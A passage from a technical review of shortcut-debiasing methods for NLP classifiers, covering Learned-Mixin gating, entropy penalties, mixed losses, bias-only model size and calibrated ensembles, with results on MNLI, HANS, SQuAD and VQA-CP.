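where m and b are the two models' lists of label probabilities. The gate g(x) is a single positive number, computed from the main model's last hidden layer. It can weaken or strengthen the shortcut but cannot reverse it, and a gate of 1 gives product of experts. The table shows what the gate does to one list of probabilities.

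| Gate g | Bias-only probabilities after the gate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.59, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.97, 0.015, 0.015 | 0.16 |

A gate of g has the same effect as a temperature of 1/g, so training can undo temperature scaling, as Learned-Mixin's results after calibration suggested.

The gate can also correct an error that calibration leaves in place. In the artificial MNLI dataset from the first section, a token indicated the right label 90% of the time in four fifths of the pairs and was random in the rest. A bias-only model given only the token cannot distinguish the two groups, so its best prediction assigns the indicated label a probability of about 0.79 in both. The gate averaged 0.00 where the token was random, which removed the false correction from that group. It averaged 1.91 where the token was informative.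 A gate of 1.91 would raise 0.79 to about 0.96, which is too high for a token that is right 90% of the time. On test data with random tokens, Learned-Mixin scored 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for product of experts and 63.2% for ordinary training. A model trained on random tokens, and so with no shortcut to learn, scored 78.9%.

### Why the gate needs a penalty

The ordinary training loss does not determine the gate. It depends only on the combined prediction, and a flexible enough main model can produce the same combined prediction with any gate, by dividing out whatever the gate lets through. With a gate of 0, the main model is an ordinary classifier and has lost nothing by the measure it trains on. Clark and colleagues saw this happen on some datasets, so they added a penalty to the loss:

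λ · H(softmax(g(x) · log b)),

where H is the entropy and λ sets the penalty's strength. Even odds have the highest entropy, so the penalty pushes the gate open.

Entropy keeps falling as the gate rises past 1, so the penalty does not hold the gate there. For an ideal main model, the best gate would be infinitely large and the correction would have no limit. In practice, the main model's limited flexibility and the length of training keep the gate finite. The strength of the correction then depends on λ and the training run as well as on the bias-only model's probabilities, so calibrating those probabilities no longer sets the threshold.

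The next table compares the method with and without the penalty. In SQuAD, a model must find the answer to a question in a passage, and the shortcut is to pick a sentence that shares words with the question. Its OOD test, AddSent, inserts a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. The TriviaQA training set leaves out questions about places, which make up the OOD test. The scores are accuracy for MNLI and HANS (with BERT), F1 for SQuAD and exact match for TriviaQA, all in percent.

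| Training | MNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) | SQuAD (ID) | AddSent (OOD) | TriviaQA (ID) | Place questions (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 | 80.6 | 42.5 | 59.3 | 41.2 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 | 78.6 | 47.2 | 60.0 | 44.4 |
| Learned-Mixin, no penalty | 84.3 | 64.0 | 80.4 | 42.3 | 61.6 | 41.2 |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 84.0 | 66.2 | 75.9 | 51.8 | 57.7 | 47.8 |

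On SQuAD, Learned-Mixin without the penalty behaves much like ordinary training, with an average gate of 0.13 on AddSent. The penalty raised that average to 5.16. The OOD score rose by more than nine points and the ID score fell by more than four, as expected from a stronger correction. However, the sentences inserted in AddSent make the shortcut point to the wrong place, so even an excessive correction could score well there.

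The gate did work without a penalty in visual question answering. In the image-question dataset VQA-CP, the usual answer to each type of question differs between the training and test sets; for "What sport" questions, it is "tennis" in one set and "skiing" in the other. Product of experts raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%, while Learned-Mixin reached 48.7%, or 52.1% with the penalty. The gate tended to be larger for questions the bias-only model was likely to get right (a rank correlation of 0.77).

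Clark and colleagues acknowledge a caveat to these penalty results, which is that they chose λ on the test sets. Their values range from 0.005 to 2.0, so a value chosen for one dataset is a poor guide to the right value for another. A value may not even transfer between shortcuts on the same dataset. Utama and colleagues used a λ of 0.03 for all their MNLI experiments, where Learned-Mixin lost 0.3 points of ID accuracy with the overlap features but 3.8 with the hypothesis-only model.

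### Mixing in the ordinary loss

Sanh and colleagues limited the correction in a simpler way, by adding ordinary cross-entropy to the product-of-experts loss:

loss = product-of-experts loss + α · ordinary cross-entropy.

They set α to 0.3 in their main experiments. With two labels, we can work out the resulting threshold. Let m be the main model's probability of entailment and c that of the two models combined, with a and q as in the theory section. The gradients of the two terms cancel when

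(c − a) + α(m − a) = 0.

The main model switches labels at m = 1/2, and at that point c equals q. The threshold on a is therefore

(q + α/2) / (1 + α),

a weighted average of q and 1/2. For α = 0.3, a q of 0.95 gives a threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.95, and even a q of 1 gives only 0.885. The mixed loss thus puts a ceiling on the damage that over-confidence can do. In the worked example from the theory section, where the calibrated value was 0.8, it would raise the scores at q = 0.95 from 55% ID and 70% OOD to 80% on both. If q is already calibrated at 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.73, which corrects slightly too little.

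The table gives the results with TinyBERT as the bias-only model and BERT-base as the main model. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for F1 on SQuAD and AddSent.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | 84.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| HANS, entailments | 98.1 | 81.1 | 94.5 |
| HANS, non-entailments | 26.7 | 56.4 | 41.4 |
| FEVER (ID) | 85.6 | 82.0 | 85.3 |
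| Fever-Symmetric (OOD) | 55.1 | 60.0 | 57.9 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 88.7 | 83.1 | 86.5 |
| AddSent (OOD) | 54.0 | 54.9 | 56.8 |

On the non-entailment half of HANS, the mixed loss kept only about half of the gain from product of experts. But product of experts also rejected 17% more of the true entailments than ordinary training did, while the mixed loss rejected only 4% more. Averaged over both halves, HANS accuracy was 62.4% for ordinary training, 68.8% for product of experts and 67.9% for the mixed loss. The mixed loss recovered almost two thirds of the in-distribution accuracy that product of experts lost on MNLI, and its overall HANS accuracy was less than a point lower, a difference well within the noise.

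An over-confident TinyBERT would explain both this pattern and the results on SQuAD, where the mixed loss beat product of experts on both tests. Once the threshold has passed the calibrated value, moving it back should raise ID and OOD accuracy together. Sanh and colleagues give no calibration error for TinyBERT, though, and suggest a different reason for the SQuAD result: the weak model may have learnt useful information there that the main model should keep. On FEVER the mixed loss traded OOD accuracy for ID accuracy, as it would if product of experts had not over-corrected. (Product of experts varied a lot on Fever-Symmetric, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.)

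Raising α increased ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, as the formula predicts for a threshold below the calibrated value. The OOD loss was small on SQuAD, where raising α from 0.1 to 1.9 increased the ID score from 85.4 to 88.1 and lowered the AddSent score from 56.7 to 55.1.

### How weak the bias-only model must be

A bias-only model that learns too much of the real task causes a more serious failure. Sanh and colleagues tried BERT models of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters as the bias-only model. As the bias-only model grew, the main model's accuracy on HANS non-entailments rose, while its MNLI accuracy fell slightly at first and then steeply. With the largest bias-only model, the main model got 97% of the non-entailments right but only 3% of the entailments, and its MNLI accuracy was 28%, below the one third expected from guessing.

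The threshold rule explains a score below chance. Suppose the whole input makes a label 90% likely and a strong bias-only model gives it 95%. The main model's threshold is then 95%, so it rejects a label that is right 90% of the time. If the bias-only model had matched the true probability, the main model would have had nothing left to learn and would have guessed. Lost training weight could also reduce a model to guessing, but it would not by itself make the model systematically wrong. The below-chance score is therefore some of the better evidence that misplaced thresholds occur, although it comes from an extreme case and nobody measured how over-confident the 41-million-parameter model was.

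At best, calibration would have brought the main model in this experiment back to chance, because the bias-only model had absorbed the signal. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) had the same problem in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. They froze smaller models that do well on their own and used them as bias-only models, but the results were always poor and sometimes close to chance.

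They trained the small and large models together, with an extra loss on the small one so that it, rather than the large one, would learn the simple patterns. On each batch, they also refit the last layer of each model separately to predict the labels as well as possible. For VQA-CP, this layer only rescales and shifts the model's scores, so refitting it resembles recalibrating both models at every training step. Without refitting, OOD accuracy on VQA-CP fell from 66.1% to 37.3% and ID accuracy from 72.7% to 49.3%. Refitting made almost no difference on HANS (64.4% with it and 64.3% without) and slightly lowered OOD accuracy on a set of animal photographs. It also discourages the two models from learning the same features, which was its main purpose, so calibration alone may not explain the large effect on VQA-CP.

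### Adding the bias-only model back

All of these methods use the main model alone at test time. Utama and colleagues tried keeping the bias-only model as well. They took a BERT debiased by product of experts and combined it with the bias-only model again for testing. MNLI accuracy returned to the level of ordinary BERT, and HANS accuracy went back to its original poor level. (They report this in words, without figures.)

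With ideal models, adding the bias-only model back would restore ID accuracy whether or not the bias-only model is calibrated. Product of experts trains the main model to be proportional to a/q, where a is the ordinary classifier's prediction and q is the bias-only model's. Multiplying by q again gives a, even if q is over-confident. The recovery on MNLI therefore doesn't help to identify the cause of the ID loss. Adding the shortcut back would also restore accuracy if the main model had learnt little from the examples that the shortcut solves.

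### Averaging a standard and a robust classifier

In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) had more success combining classifiers at test time. They paired a standard classifier with a robust one, which an earlier method had made less dependent on shortcuts. Using only ID data, they chose a temperature for each classifier so that its average confidence matched its accuracy, and then averaged their predicted probabilities. Some of the robust classifiers ignored suspect inputs, for example, and others were pretrained networks with only the last layer trained, but none came from product of experts.

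They tested the method on 11 natural shifts, such as satellite images from a new region or photographs of new species, and on three datasets in which a shortcut reverses. The OOD score for those three is the accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut. The table gives mean accuracy in percent. The ensemble's OOD score on the reversed shortcuts is calculated from the published averages over 11 and 14 datasets.

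| Classifier | Natural shifts, ID | Natural shifts, OOD | Reversed shortcuts, ID | Reversed shortcuts, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 | 88.0 | 60.9 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 | 87.0 | 83.2 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 | 89.0 | about 75 |

On natural shifts, the ensemble of a standard and a robust classifier has higher ID and OOD accuracy than either classifier alone. Part of the gain comes from averaging any two classifiers. On six of the datasets, averaging two robust classifiers gave 76.2% OOD accuracy, almost the same as the 76.5% from averaging one standard and one robust classifier. The mixed pair's advantage was mainly in ID accuracy, which was 91.8%, against 89.7% for the two robust classifiers.

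Calibration matters here because, with two labels, the average always gives the label of the more confident member when the two disagree. Suppose the standard classifier would give entailment 0.6 if it were calibrated, and the robust one gives it 0.25. The average is 0.425, so the ensemble answers "non-entailment". If the standard classifier is over-confident and gives 0.9, the average is 0.575 and the answer changes to "entailment". Kumar and colleagues make the same argument for adding logits. If one member's logits are multiplied by a large enough constant, the ensemble always gives that member's answer. If both members are over-confident by the same factor, the ensemble's answers do not change.

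Across all 14 datasets, calibration raised the ensemble's OOD accuracy from 73.1% to 74.7% and its ID accuracy from 89.4% to 90.0%. The largest visible gain on a natural shift was for classifiers trained on sketches and tested on photographs, whose accuracy rose from 78.7% to 86.1%. Choosing the two members' weights to maximise ID accuracy gave a lower OOD accuracy of 72.1%, as expected, because relying on the shortcut raises ID accuracy.

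### Missing, uninformative and reversed shortcuts

Kumar and colleagues use a simplified model to explain the difference between natural shifts and reversed shortcuts. In it, the standard classifier uses only the shortcut, the robust one uses only the signal, and the shortcut and signal are independent given the label. If both classifiers are calibrated on ID data and the labels are balanced, combining them by adding their logits, as in the decomposition from the first section, gives the best possible ID accuracy.

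The OOD outcome depends on how the shortcut predictor behaves on OOD data. For example, an input's signal might make entailment 30% likely, while the shortcut predictor assigns entailment a probability of 0.8 whenever overlap is high. The table shows the outcome for four kinds of test data.

| Test data | Shortcut predictor | Combined answer | Combined answer is right | Signal's answer is right |
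|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.8 | entailment | 63% | 37% |
| Shortcut missing | 0.5 | non-entailment | 70% | 70% |
| Shortcut present but uninformative | 0.8 | entailment | 30% | 70% |
| Shortcut reversed | 0.8 | entailment | 10% | 90% |

The ensemble's accuracy under a shift depends on the kind of shift, which cannot be predicted from ID data. If the shortcut is missing from the input, the shortcut predictor gives even odds, so the ensemble's prediction depends only on the signal. The ensemble also does well if the shortcut and the signal become less reliable by the same factor, because their relative strength stays the same. If the shortcut is present but reversed, the shortcut predictor is confidently wrong. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ensemble's accuracy then lies between those of its two members, as it did in their experiments.

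This largely reconciles their success with the failure on HANS. Every HANS pair has high overlap, so the shortcut is always present but does not predict the label, as in the third row. Adding the bias-only model back makes the classifier predict "entailment" as confidently as before. Many natural shifts are closer to the second row. For example, a classifier may recognise sloth bears by their shaggy manes, which polar bears lack.

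The two experiments also add different models. Utama and colleagues restored the bias-only model, which cancels the debiasing completely. Kumar and colleagues added a standard classifier, which in practice uses some signal as well as the shortcut, so the ensemble counts the signal twice and the shortcut once. For the input in the table, an ideal standard classifier gives entailment 0.63 and the robust one gives 0.30, so the average is below 1/2 and the answer stays "non-entailment".

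One of the three reversed datasets, a version of MNLI, tests this on language. Negation words are associated with the "contradiction" label in training, and the test score is for the worst-performing group. The standard classifier scored 82.9% ID and 65.5% OOD, and the robust one scored 81.5% and 77.4%. Averaging their probabilities without calibration gave 82.9% and 72.4%. This recovered all of the ID loss and kept more than half of the OOD gain, whereas restoring a bias-only model would have been expected to lose the whole gain.

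A third option is to restore only the part of the shortcut that still holds. The answer to a "How many" question is likely to be a number in any dataset, even if the most common number changes. In their VQA-CP experiments, Clark and colleagues used the small model at test time only to rule out answers it gave a very low probability. They set the cut-off so that it removed the correct answer less than 0.1% of the time on ID data. Ruling out these answers raised ID accuracy from 72.7% to 74.0% and OOD accuracy from 66.1% to 68.4%. Uniform over-confidence should do little harm here, because fitting the cut-off to observed errors adjusts it to the model's probabilities.
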